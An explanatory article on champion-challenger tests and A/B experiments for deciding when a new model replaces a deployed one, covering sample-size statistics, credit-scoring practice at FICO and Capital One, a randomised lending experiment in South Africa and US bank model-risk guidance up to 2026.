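# Champion-challenger tests and A/B experiments as the basis for replacing a deployed model

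## How a live comparison decides which model stays

Champion-challenger testing is a way to decide whether a new model should replace the one an organisation already uses. A model is a program that turns information about a case into a score, a ranking or a reply, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, the order of products on a shopping page or a chatbot's answer to a customer. The organisation gives the new model, the challenger, a share of its live cases and compares the business results with those of the current model, the champion. If the challenger does better, it becomes the champion for all cases, a step engineers call promotion.

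Lenders have used champion-challenger tests since the 1980s. Web companies make much the same comparison with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the old or the new version.

### Why stored data are not enough

Offline evaluation, the easy way to compare two models, means running both on old records and counting the mistakes. But a lender's records contain repayment histories only for the applicants it accepted, so nobody can check how a challenger would have done with those the champion turned away. A shopping site's records have a similar gap, since customers could click only on products that the old ranking showed them.

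*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) examines what an organisation should do when it gains a new source of information about its customers, such as open-banking records. The organisation's old files lack the new fields, so it has to train the challenger on a small set of recent cases. The challenger may start out worse than the champion and overtake it only as more data arrive.

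Old records can also be misleading about causes. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) explains that heavy users see more errors and also cancel less, so the crashes don't cause them to stay. When the false explanation is more plausible, an analyst who has only the records could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

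A company can measure how well scores on stored data predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025) did this at the German online shop OTTO in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*. They split traffic into five random groups of about 5.3 million impressions each and gave each group a different setting of one recommendation model. The offline scores did predict live behaviour, but a better score did not improve every live result. When recall (roughly, how often the next item a customer clicked was among the model's top 20 suggestions) rose by 1%, the click-through rate rose by 0.9%, while the share of clicks that led to an order fell by 0.2%. Only the live test could establish that units sold still went up on balance.

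Experts' intuition is a poor substitute for a live comparison. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, after years of tuning, the figure was around 10 to 20%.

Konishi and Ushiku (2026), however, found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, even though it estimates each algorithm's performance more accurately. An A/B test measures the two algorithms on different people, so chance differences between the groups can raise one score and lower the other. Offline evaluation scores both on the same records. An unusual batch of records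 tends to shift both scores in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when the scores are subtracted. This matters most when the two algorithms perform similarly, but it does not make up for outcomes missing from the records.

### The steps, from candidate to promotion

A comparison begins with a candidate that differs from the champion in a specific way. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* gives the example of a lender setting a looser or stricter threshold for accepting risk. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, sells software for such tests.

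Checks on stored data come next, mainly to weed out weak candidates. FICO recommends simulating a strategy on historical data to see whether it deserves a live trial. The travel site Booking.com's rule, given in *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), is to test every model change live but skip candidates that do not look promising offline. Some teams also test the candidate by hand with hostile input. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), one engineer describes a closed environment in which staff posed as customers and said offensive things to a chatbot to see whether it would swear back.

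Many teams then run the challenger in shadow mode. It receives the same live inputs as the champion, and the system logs its outputs without showing them to customers. Engineers can compare the two models' logs and safely catch crashes, slow responses or strange scores. But they cannot learn how people would have reacted to the outputs. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an account of interviews with engineers, makes this point about recommendation systems, where users cannot interact with suggestions they never see.

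A live comparison requires serving some customers with the challenger. Teams usually start with a very small share of traffic to catch gross errors, then widen it. The split must be random. In practice, a program scrambles each user's identifier into a number and uses that number to assign a version, so the same person gets the same version on every visit. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the model. Both versions must also run at the same time, because if only the challenger ran in December, Christmas shopping would affect its results. And one user's version must not affect another user's behaviour, an assumption that often fails on social networks.

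Kohavi and Longbotham advise running the test for at least one full week, because weekends differ from weekdays, and preferably for several, because people sometimes react to novelty itself. The organisation should fix the length beforehand. Adobe's *How long should you run an A/B test?* explains that stopping as soon as the results look good can turn a lucky streak into a win, whereas an unlucky streak only prolongs the test.

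Digalakis and colleagues allow three actions at the end of a comparison: switch to the challenger, discard it, or keep collecting data. New data, retraining and deployment all cost money, and a delay postpones any gain. In their credit-scoring study, procedures that judged the challenger only on its latest results often discarded promising models because of noisy early estimates. But a challenger that improves slowly may not be worth further evaluation, even if it would eventually win.

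### How many users it takes

The test estimates the average treatment effect, which is the average result if everyone got the challenger minus the average result if everyone got the champion. Nobody can observe both results for the same person on the same occasion, but with random assignment, the difference between the two group averages is a fair estimate of this effect.

The estimate has a margin of error. If each group, or arm, has n users and the metric varies between users with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of tests. When the interval excludes zero, analysts call the result statistically significant at the 5% level. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the organisation accepts. If the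 two models were equally good, 5% of tests would still show a significant difference.

Statistical power concerns the opposite mistake. It is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, δ, if the effect is real, and the usual target is 80%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show how the two standards together fix the size of the test. To keep false alarms at 5%, the estimate must clear 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. The effect therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which statisticians round up:

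n = 16 × variance / (effect squared), per arm.

Suppose a shop has a conversion rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of visitors buy something, and the owner wants to detect a change of 0.25 percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in this case. The effect squared is 0.0025² = 0.00000625. The formula gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00000625 = 121,600 users per arm, or 243,200 in all. If the challenger finishes exactly 0.25 points ahead, the confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.42 points, so the gain is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

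Because the effect is squared in the formula, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users. An uneven split also requires more users. If the owner exposes only 10% of visitors to the challenger, the same test needs about 676,000 visitors in total, nearly 2.8 times as many as with an even split. The formula also requires a value for δ before there are any results, and *Effect Size Estimation for Duration Recommendation in Online Experiments* (2023) argues that relying on experimenters to supply one is impractical for a large testing service.

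The chance that a statistically significant win is false depends on how often challengers are real improvements. People often mistake it for 5% when the test uses the 5% significance level. Kohavi and colleagues cite a success rate of 8% for search at Airbnb. At that rate, 80 of 1,000 challengers are real improvements, and a test with 80% power detects 64 of them. Of the other 920, 2.5% will look significantly better by luck (another 2.5% will look significantly worse), which adds 23 false wins. About 26% of the 87 wins are therefore false. At 20% power, the share rises to 59%.

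Statistically significant results are most misleading when the test is small. Kohavi and colleagues criticize a published case in which a new web page appeared to raise conversions by 337%, with 12 sales from 75 visitors against 3 from 82 for the old page. The result was statistically significant, but they put the probability that it was a false positive at 63%. Detecting a 10% improvement would have required 41,642 visitors per arm.

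### A test that informs and a rule that decides

A test yields an estimate, which a team must then turn into a decision about which version to launch. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) call a standing procedure for doing this a decision rule. The simplest rule launches whichever version did best on the main metric. Others also require statistical significance, or block a launch that harms a protected metric such as the crash rate. When Chou and colleagues reviewed 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a different rule would have raised the cumulative gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted that rule. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) also treats the release decision as something to design, combining many separate statistical tests into one decision.

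Kohavi, Tang and Xu treat the test as one piece of evidence among several and advise managers to weigh it alongside surveys and the cost of maintaining the new code. *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn*, which Jennings wrote as FICO's chief research officer, goes further and recommends running some challengers well outside normal practice, to gather data rather than to beat the champion.

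Most organisations probably combine automatic rules with human judgment. The 18 engineers whom Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed in 2021 and 2022 reviewed the metrics and supervised each promotion by hand. Yet one described something close to an automatic rule, under which a significant rise in subscriptions cleared a model for full deployment. Another worked at a company that sometimes held back changes despite better overall metrics, because it had reserved resources for critical customers such as hospitals early in the Covid pandemic. A person reviewing the results can make that kind of exception even when the metrics in a promotion rule don't account for it.

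### What the metric stands for

Before a test starts, the organisation should agree on its overall evaluation criterion, the metric or weighted set of metrics used to decide which version wins. The criterion has to be measurable within the few weeks of a test, but the organisation's real goals, such as customer loyalty, take years to measure. The criterion is therefore nearly always a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

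Suppose the managers of a telephone helpline want callers' problems solved. That is hard to observe, so they use call length as a proxy. A short call often does mean a quick solution, but whether the advice was correct is an unmeasured property. If the managers test two scripts and keep whichever produces shorter calls, a script that hurries people off the line can win.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. People then have an incentive to make any change that raises the number, including changes that do nothing for the goal behind it.

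A metric can correlate strongly with the desired outcome and still be a poor basis for choosing a model. Chou and colleagues point out that highly engaged users of a service are more likely to stay, whether or not a change that raises engagement makes anyone stay longer. Random assignment guarantees a fair estimate of the metric but does not show whether the metric was a good one.

### Two traditions, one method

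Champion-challenger tests and A/B tests use the same statistics when assignment is random, although FICO presents them as different tools. According to FICO, challengers get under 10% of traffic and are used for complex matters such as risk models, while A/B tests split traffic evenly and are used for simple ones such as button colours. But A/B tests are used for complex matters too. Amazon used one to choose a search algorithm that raised its revenue by 3%. A/B tests can also compare more than two variants, contrary to FICO's claim, as Google did when it tested 41 shades of blue.

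Champion-challenger tests in lending and A/B experiments online differ mainly in the conditions under which they are run. A shop sees a purchase within minutes, whereas a lender may wait a long time to learn that a loan has gone bad. According to FICO's *Adaptive Control*, the full effect of an action can take months or years to appear. Bank supervisors also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by competent, independent people with the standing to force changes. A shop that reorders its product page faces no such requirement. A lender that must wait a year for its losses to appear can also finish very few tests, while Bing alone runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, most of them for gains of a percent or two at best.

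## Banks test challengers on part of their accounts, from the 1980s

After approving a customer, a card issuer must decide whether to raise the credit limit, whether to send a new card when the old one expires, and how soon to telephone if the customer misses a payment. In the mid-1980s Fair Isaac, now called FICO, began selling software that made these decisions automatically. The company dates the first version to 1986 and later named the product TRIAD. TRIAD is an adaptive control system, a type of software that lets a lender run two sets of rules side by side and keep the better one.

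### How the software divides the accounts

An adaptive control system usually starts from a behaviour score, a single number that ranks a customer's risk of default based on their payments, spending and arrears. The software combines the score with other facts to sort accounts into groups, and the lender chooses an action for each group. For example, customers with high scores who use most of their credit limit might have it raised by 20%. American Banker's *Fair, Issac Promises Faster Credit Scoring With 3 New Products* describes a version of TRIAD that could sort customers on up to 15 variables, including credit limit, interest income and account history. Lenders call the full set of groups and actions a strategy.

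To run a test, the lender writes a second strategy, the challenger. The software randomly assigns a small percentage of cases to it and leaves the rest with the champion, as FICO's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* explains. Several tests can run at once on separate customers. In one FICO example, a bank tries a new credit-limit rule on 10% of its customers and a new collections rule on another 10%, without either test affecting the other. The remaining 80% stay with the champion.

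The two strategies have to run at the same time, as in any A/B test, because loan losses can change for reasons unrelated to the strategy. At the American card company Capital One, the share of loans written off, after recoveries, fell from 5.33% in 1998 to 3.85% in 1999. Capital One credited a better economy and more success in recovering old debts. If it had introduced a new lending policy on 1 January 1999 that had no effect, a before-and-after comparison would have made the policy seem to cut the loss rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

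By 2007 TRIAD had about 300 users, and a Fair Isaac executive said in Credit Union Times' *Navy Federal Depends on TRIAD to Help Automate Human Decisions* (2007) that they held about 65% of the world's credit card accounts. FICO now claims over 65% of card decisions worldwide. Both figures come from the seller and count all accounts or decisions that pass through the software, not just those in a test. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many American banks. Its *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of card lenders, notes that many large banks used TRIAD or something like it, while smaller banks might lack the money or the systems.

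### Capital One makes testing its business

In the late 1980s American banks offered nearly everyone the same credit card, at about 19% interest with a $20 annual fee. Two young consultants, Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris, thought a bank could use data to offer different terms to different people. *Capital One's Secret to Success* (Snyder, 2022) recounts that they held about 30 meetings with banks before Signet Bank, a small Virginia lender, adopted the idea and hired them. Signet spun off the card business in 1994 as Capital One.

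Capital One tried each idea on a small scale and committed a large marketing budget only after the idea had worked. Its *1998 Annual Report* (1998) reports 27,000 tests for the year. The company reported 36,114 for 1999 and, in its *2000 Annual Report* (2000), more than 45,000 for 2000. These counts are probably approximate, since Capital One called the 1999 figure a 25% increase, which implies about 28,900 tests in 1998. They also cover much more than lending decisions. The 1998 total includes tests of prices, card features and marketing channels as well as credit policies and collections, so many were probably more like a web company's test of an advertisement than a year-long trial of a lending rule.

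Capital One grew from 5 million customers in 1994 to nearly 34 million in 2000, and its executives gave the testing much of the credit. The testing's contribution is hard to judge because the company also doubled its marketing spending between 1998 and 2000, to $906 million, and nobody could observe how it would have done without the tests.

A test also shows only how customers behave in the economy at the time. American Banker's *Capital One Fanaticism Works*, published in 2001 as a recession threatened, pointed out that the company could not test what a long slowdown would do to its customers. Random assignment doesn't help, because both groups live through the same good years. A challenger that lends to people who pay reliably only while they have work can win in a boom and do worse than the champion in a recession. Capital One's loans held up better than those of other big banks in the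 2008 financial crisis, according to Snyder, but its tests in the 1990s could not have predicted this.

### A better score or a better policy

A bank needs a policy to turn a credit score into an action. The simplest policy is a cut-off, a score below which the bank refuses the application. Other policies set the credit limit or the day on which a collector first calls. A challenger can differ from the champion in its scoring model, its policy or both, and the bank needs to know which it is testing.

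A bank with two models for scoring existing customers can compare them on the same accounts, without a random split. Both models score every customer, the bank treats everyone as before, and a year later analysts check which model ranked more of the eventual defaulters near the bottom. This works because a score has no effect on a customer until the bank acts on it.

A credit policy affects the customer, because someone with a higher limit can borrow more, which changes both the interest they pay and their chance of getting into financial trouble. The bank therefore has to assign customers at random to the champion or the challenger policy.

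*Implementing a competing limit increase challenger strategy to a retail-banking segment* (Nolan, 2008) describes a test of this kind at a South African bank. The bank reviewed the overdraft limits on its cheque accounts only once a year, using cautious rules. Nolan calculated new limits from each customer's behaviour score and the money flowing through the account, then tried them on a random sample of customers who seemed low-risk and interested in credit. The bank was to judge the result on risk, revenue, how many customers accepted the offer and how many stayed. A win would have shown that the new limits were better without showing that the behaviour score was an improvement.

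A bank can easily change its lending policy by accident when it changes its model. The FDIC's manual gives the example of two families of American credit scores. The classic FICO score runs from 300 to 850, while VantageScore, which the credit bureaus introduced in 2006, ran from 501 to 990. The same person would often get a higher number on the newer scale. If a bank switched to VantageScore and kept its cut-off at 660, it would probably approve more people and suffer more defaults, even if the new score ranked applicants better. To compare the models fairly, the bank should set the cut-offs so that both models approve the same share of applicants, and compare the default rates.

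### How many accounts a credit test needs

Lenders usually give a challenger a small share of accounts to limit the damage if it fails. The formula in the previous section assumed two equal groups. For unequal groups, where each challenger account has k champion accounts to compare with, the number of challenger accounts for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

n = 7.85 × variance × (1 + 1/k) / (effect squared).

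With k = 1 this gives the earlier formula, since 7.85 × 2 is about 16.

Suppose 4% of accounts default within a year under the champion, and the bank wants to detect a difference of half a percentage point. The variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025. With a 90/10 split, k is 9, so the bank needs 7.85 × 0.0384 × 1.111 / 0.000025, or about 13,400 challenger accounts. Another 120,600 accounts stay on the champion, for a total of 134,000.

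An even split would need only about 48,200 accounts in total, but 24,100 of them would be on the challenger. A bank with millions of accounts will usually prefer the uneven split because it exposes fewer customers to a strategy that may turn out badly. The additional accounts it needs are on the champion, where those customers would have been anyway.

Even at this size, the decision depends on a small number of customers. A 4% default rate means 536 defaults among the 13,400 challenger accounts, and a 3.5% rate means 469, so the difference between an ordinary result and a clear improvement is 67 customers. If the challenger finishes half a point ahead, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points.

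Enrolling enough customers for a test can take longer than waiting for its results. A bank that opens 5,000 accounts a month would need more than two years to enrol 134,000 new customers, then another year to see whether the last of them repaid. Capital One added 14,000 accounts a day in 1998 and could have enrolled the same number in ten days. Tests on existing cardholders avoid the enrolment delay because the bank can assign all the cardholders at once.

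Small tests can miss serious harm. Nolan's sample had 1,000 customers. If about 4% of such customers normally default, a sample of that size can reliably detect only a change of at least about 1.7 percentage points, however many champion accounts the bank has for comparison. A rise in defaults from 4% to 5% would probably not have been statistically significant. A bank that took that result as proof of safety could adopt a policy that raised its defaults by a quarter.

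### Income comes first and losses follow

A lender starts earning from a new loan almost at once. The loss on a bad loan appears much later, because the customer has to stop paying and the lender then waits before recording the loss. Capital One charged off card loans, or recorded them as losses, when they were 180 days past due.

Suppose a challenger lowers the cut-off and brings in 1,000 extra customers. Each borrows $1,000, and each one who pays earns the bank $5 a month after costs. But 100 of them stop paying after three months.

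After six months, the bank has earned $15,000 from the first three months, when everyone paid, and $13,500 from the next three, when 900 did. It has charged off nothing, so the looser policy appears to have made $28,500. The other 100 customers missed their first payment at the end of month four, so their debts reach 180 days past due at the end of month ten, and the bank charges off $100,000. By then it has earned $46,500, so the apparent profit has become a loss of $53,500. The 900 paying customers would need another twelve months to earn that back, provided none of them defaulted.

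Early results therefore favour looser lending even when accounts are assigned at random. Adding accounts makes the six-month figure more precise but does not remove this bias. A web company can face a similar problem when an effect on its users builds up slowly.

Late fees make the early figures look even better, because customers who fall behind pay extra charges before some of them default. A group heading for losses can therefore bring in unusually high income for a while. Capital One's late fees on the loans on its balance sheet rose from $132 million in 1997 to $479 million in 1999, and the company cited larger and more frequent late fees as a main reason for its higher income per dollar lent. It also warned that some of its target customers might fall behind more often and pay more in fees as a result.

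Fast growth hides losses in the same way. New accounts immediately add to the total amount lent but contribute few charge-offs at first, so they pull the overall loss rate down. At the end of 1999, 60% of Capital One's accounts were less than eighteen months old, and the company told investors that losses could rise as these accounts aged. For a fair test, a bank should compare challenger accounts with champion accounts opened in the same month, and measure both at the same age.

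In 1998, Capital One boasted that half of what it was marketing had not existed six months earlier. Under the 180-day rule, a credit card less than six months old cannot yet have produced a charge-off, so the company must have relied partly on forecasts and early signs of trouble instead of waiting for charge-offs.

Banks commonly use late payment as an early sign. For prime customers, according to the FDIC, lenders normally count an account as bad once it is 90 days late, three months before a charge-off at 180 days. This proxy metric can mislead if the challenger changes how late payers behave. For instance, a new collections strategy might persuade people to make one small payment that resets the count of days late, without making them any more likely to clear the debt. Even with an early measure, a year is a short test for a lending policy. FICO built its scores to predict serious lateness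 over the 24 months after scoring.

### The applicants a bank turned away

Waiting does not supply the missing repayment histories of applicants whom the bank refused, and those are the people a new model might approve.

Suppose a champion and a challenger score the same 10,000 applicants, each with its cut-off set to approve 6,000. Both models approve the same 5,000 people and refuse the same 3,000. Of the remaining 2,000, the champion would approve 1,000 and refuse the rest, while the challenger would do the opposite.

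Both models approve the same 5,000 people, and if 3% of them default, each model has 150 defaults from that group. The difference between the models comes entirely from the people whom only one of them would approve, 1,000 for each model. Suppose 12% of the champion's 1,000 default, and 6% of the challenger's. The champion then has 270 defaults among its 6,000 loans, or 4.5%, and the challenger has 210, or 3.5%.

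The bank's old records contain the 12% figure but not the 6% figure, because the champion refused everyone in the second group. If analysts test both models only on past loans, they can see that the challenger would refuse some bad customers, but not whether the people it would accept instead are any better.

A live test fills the gap by lending to some of these people. Comparing only the two disputed groups also takes far fewer loans. In this example, detecting the one-point difference between the two full sets of approved applicants would take about 6,100 loans on each side. Detecting the six-point difference between the disputed groups would take about 360 from each, because that comparison leaves out the thousands of customers on whom the models agree, who would otherwise dilute the difference.

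Many lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid if accepted. In a simple version, analysts build a model from the approved customers and use it to predict each rejected applicant's chance of default. They then add those predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes and build the final model from the combined data. The FDIC describes a typical sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

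The predictions are reliable only if refused and approved applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally well, and often they would not. A loan officer may have approved one person with a poor score because she brought a letter confirming a new job, and refused another who had no such letter. If nobody entered the letter in the database, their records could be the same. Reject inference would then underestimate the refused applicant's risk, and no amount of old data would reveal the mistake.

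A lender can observe how applicants just below the cut-off repay by approving a random selection of them. If it approves one in ten, each loan represents ten similar applicants, so analysts can give it a weight of ten. This does not show how applicants far below the cut-off would repay.

The FDIC's manual dismisses the idea of making loans solely to improve a model when the bank would otherwise refuse them, because this would cost too much and could do harm. The objection is strongest when the loans are large or the applicants have very poor records. It is weaker for small loans to applicants close to the cut-off, where the old policy may have been wrong. Capital One limited its exposure by starting customers with weak credit on low limits and by offering secured cards, which required a deposit that reduced the loss on a default. Such accounts yield repayment data about people whom other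 banks refused, although a deposit may attract more careful customers and give them a stronger reason to pay.

### A lending experiment that also measured the borrowers

A lender in South Africa tried approving loan applicants at random in 2004 because its managers believed branch staff were refusing too many people. Karlan and Zinman designed the experiment and tracked both the applicants and the lender's profit (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2008).

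The lender made small loans to working people who could not easily borrow from banks. The standard loan for a new customer ran for four months at an annual rate of about 200%. The typical loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the borrower's monthly income before tax. About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches over two months. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them in the usual way and set aside 705 as far too risky. The other 787 were marginal applicants, whom the lender would normally have refused but who might have been able to repay.

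A computer program then randomly selected 325 of the 787 applicants for the loan officers to approve, leaving 462 as a comparison group. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of selection and those with worse scores had a 25% chance, and the researchers allowed for this in their analysis. The applicants did not know that chance had played any part.

Staff lent to only 53% of the people the program selected for approval, because their pay depended partly on how well loans performed. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone selected with everyone not selected, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have biased the results, because staff had presumably picked the safest applicants. Since only about half of those selected got a loan, the effect on an actual borrower should be roughly twice the difference between the groups.

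Using cautious assumptions about costs, Karlan and Zinman estimated a profit of about $32 per marginal loan, though they called the exact amounts speculative. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary loans to new customers, and the marginal loans were less profitable. The decision would therefore have depended on whether the lender used total profit, which favoured the looser policy because the extra loans were profitable on average, or average profit per loan, which favoured the stricter one.

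An independent firm that did not know about the experiment surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months after they applied. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Everyone had been employed when they applied, so the loans probably helped some of them keep their jobs, perhaps by paying for transport or a car repair. But when asked about their job histories, selected applicants were only 2.8 points less likely to report having left a job, so the true effect may well be smaller than 11 points. Selected households were also 5.8 points less likely to report that someone had gone hungry in the past month, compared with 14% of the whole sample who reported hunger.

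The survey also found signs of harm. Stress was about 8% higher in the selected group, though that result alone could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). A combined measure of stress and depression was worse by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.06). A software fault made the survey skip these questions for nearly half the sample, so the findings are less certain. Accounts also differ on who was harmed. Karlan and Zinman found the harm among women but not men. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a later summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs poverty experiments, reports no significant effect among women, while men reported more stress but fewer symptoms of depression.

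With so many outcomes, some would look significant by luck, so Karlan and Zinman combined them all into a single index, where a higher number meant a better life. The selected group scored 0.07 standard deviations higher, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Karlan and Zinman also checked credit records for up to 27 months, in case the loans had trapped people in debt. Selected applicants were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score at all, and their scores were no lower on average.

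If the lender had recorded only profit, it would have missed all of these effects on borrowers, including the jobs kept, the meals not skipped and the added stress. It also could not have distinguished this policy from one that earned the same $32 a loan but left people worse off, because borrowers can keep up their payments by going without food.

The South African results do not show that looser lending generally helps people. When the same researchers randomised approvals for small business owners in Manila, the evidence did not support the usual claim that access to credit raises business profits, business size and household spending (Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*). *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes an experiment in which a digital lender approved some applicants it would normally have refused. The researchers interviewed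 1,618 people about three months later. Approval increased borrowing from the lender by $30 on average, but the improvement in a 14-question measure of financial health was not statistically significant.

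## Bank supervisors ask for more than a winning challenger, 1997 to 2026

American bank supervisors have long expected a new model to do more than beat the old one. In its 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wanted a bank to check that the people in the development data resembled its own customers, that the model complied with fair-lending law, and that borrowers kept behaving as the model predicted.

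In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued broader guidance on bank models, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026 they and the FDIC withdrew both texts and issued SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept the three parts of validation (checking that a model works as intended): conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. They also kept effective challenge, the critical review of a model by independent experts.

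### What each check can find

Reviewers judge a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, including its assumptions and the data behind it. They may notice from the list of inputs that a challenger won its live test only because the economy was strong. The OCC worried about this in 1997 with scoring models for small-business loans, which banks had used only in prosperous years. It wanted the models tested again when the economy weakened.

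For models too complicated to check against theory, the agencies now suggest measures of interpretability, which show how a model reaches its scores, or a comparison with other models. Comparison is the weaker check, because two models built on the same data can share a flaw.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened. A champion-challenger test shows only which of two models did better, and both may be badly wrong. In one OCC example, a model's development data contained 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but the ratio among the bank's current customers is only 30 to 1. Higher scores still mean safer customers, so the model ranks people correctly, but the share of bad accounts at that score has almost doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. A challenger with this fault could still beat a champion with a worse one, and the bank would then charge new customers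 too little for the risk.

Outcomes analysis can also show that a model did not cause a bank's losses. The OCC described banks that offered credit to people within a range of scores and lost far more than planned, although borrowers at each score repaid much as predicted. The losses were higher because people with weaker scores had accepted the offer more often than people with stronger ones. Suppose a bank expects half its new customers to come from a group with 2% losses and half from a group with 6% losses, for an average of 4%. If three-quarters come from the riskier group, the average rises to 5%. A bank that looked only at profit might discard a good scoring model when the problem was how it had targeted the offer.

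Monitoring matters most after promotion, because once the challenger handles every account, the bank has no champion group left to compare it with. The OCC asked for front-end reports, which compare new applicants with the people in the development data, and back-end reports, which track late payments and losses. A bank can produce front-end reports soon after launch, but back-end reports take longer because a borrower's true quality may not show for 18 to 24 months. A change in applicants can therefore serve as an early warning. The OCC also recommended logging events, such as changes in lending strategy, to help analysts later tell whether the model had got worse or the bank had started attracting different customers.

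In an effective challenge, reviewers can also question the metric or notice that the bank plans to use the model for a new purpose. For example, the OCC doubted that a model built for business loans under $250,000 was safe to use on loans of $1 million. Reviewers need standing because they may have to stop a challenger that has already won. A web company, by contrast, is free to follow a test result over its experts' objections, as one did with a chat model in 2025.

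### What the agencies changed in 2026

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the changes, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance may still matter to smaller banks that have many complex models or do more than traditional community banking.

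The agencies also wrote that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. In a footnote, the agencies kept their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance when it promotes a challenger, but can act if the result is unsafe lending.

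Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may use a model before it is validated if a business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. A live test on 5% of accounts is one way to limit use, but it still exposes the customers in the test to any fault that reviewers have not yet found.

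The agencies softened their position on independence too. Orrick notes that SR 11-7 dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the bank's organisation chart. Independence remains part of effective challenge, but banks have more freedom in how they arrange it. The agencies also dropped the part of the old guidance closest to a champion-challenger test, a detailed discussion of parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank checks the forecasts of a model and its revised version against the same results.

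SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly, leaving out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A challenger that changes only the rules for raising credit limits may therefore fall outside the guidance, even if it affects customers more than a new score would.

The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including most credit scores. The OCC said in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

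The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for the excluded systems, announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general. In the framework, the OCC suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. It points out that a simple program with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps staff draft internal documents.

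Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework does suggest monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An ordinary A/B test is poor at finding such events. If a new assistant makes a ruinous payment for one customer in 50,000, a test on 10,000 customers has about an 82% chance of missing the problem.

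### Looking for a fairer challenger

Fair lending is the clearest example of something the law may require but profit does not measure. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of such a characteristic, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient business reason.

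Suppose 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for loans. The champion approves 60% of the white applicants and 54% of the Black applicants, a total of 5,880 people. The challenger approves 61.5% and 48%, which is also 5,880 people. If the challenger's borrowers default slightly less often, it wins on profit, even though it refuses 120 more Black applicants than the champion.

Analysts measure the gap with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The ratio is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 for the champion and 0.48/0.615 = 0.78 for the challenger.

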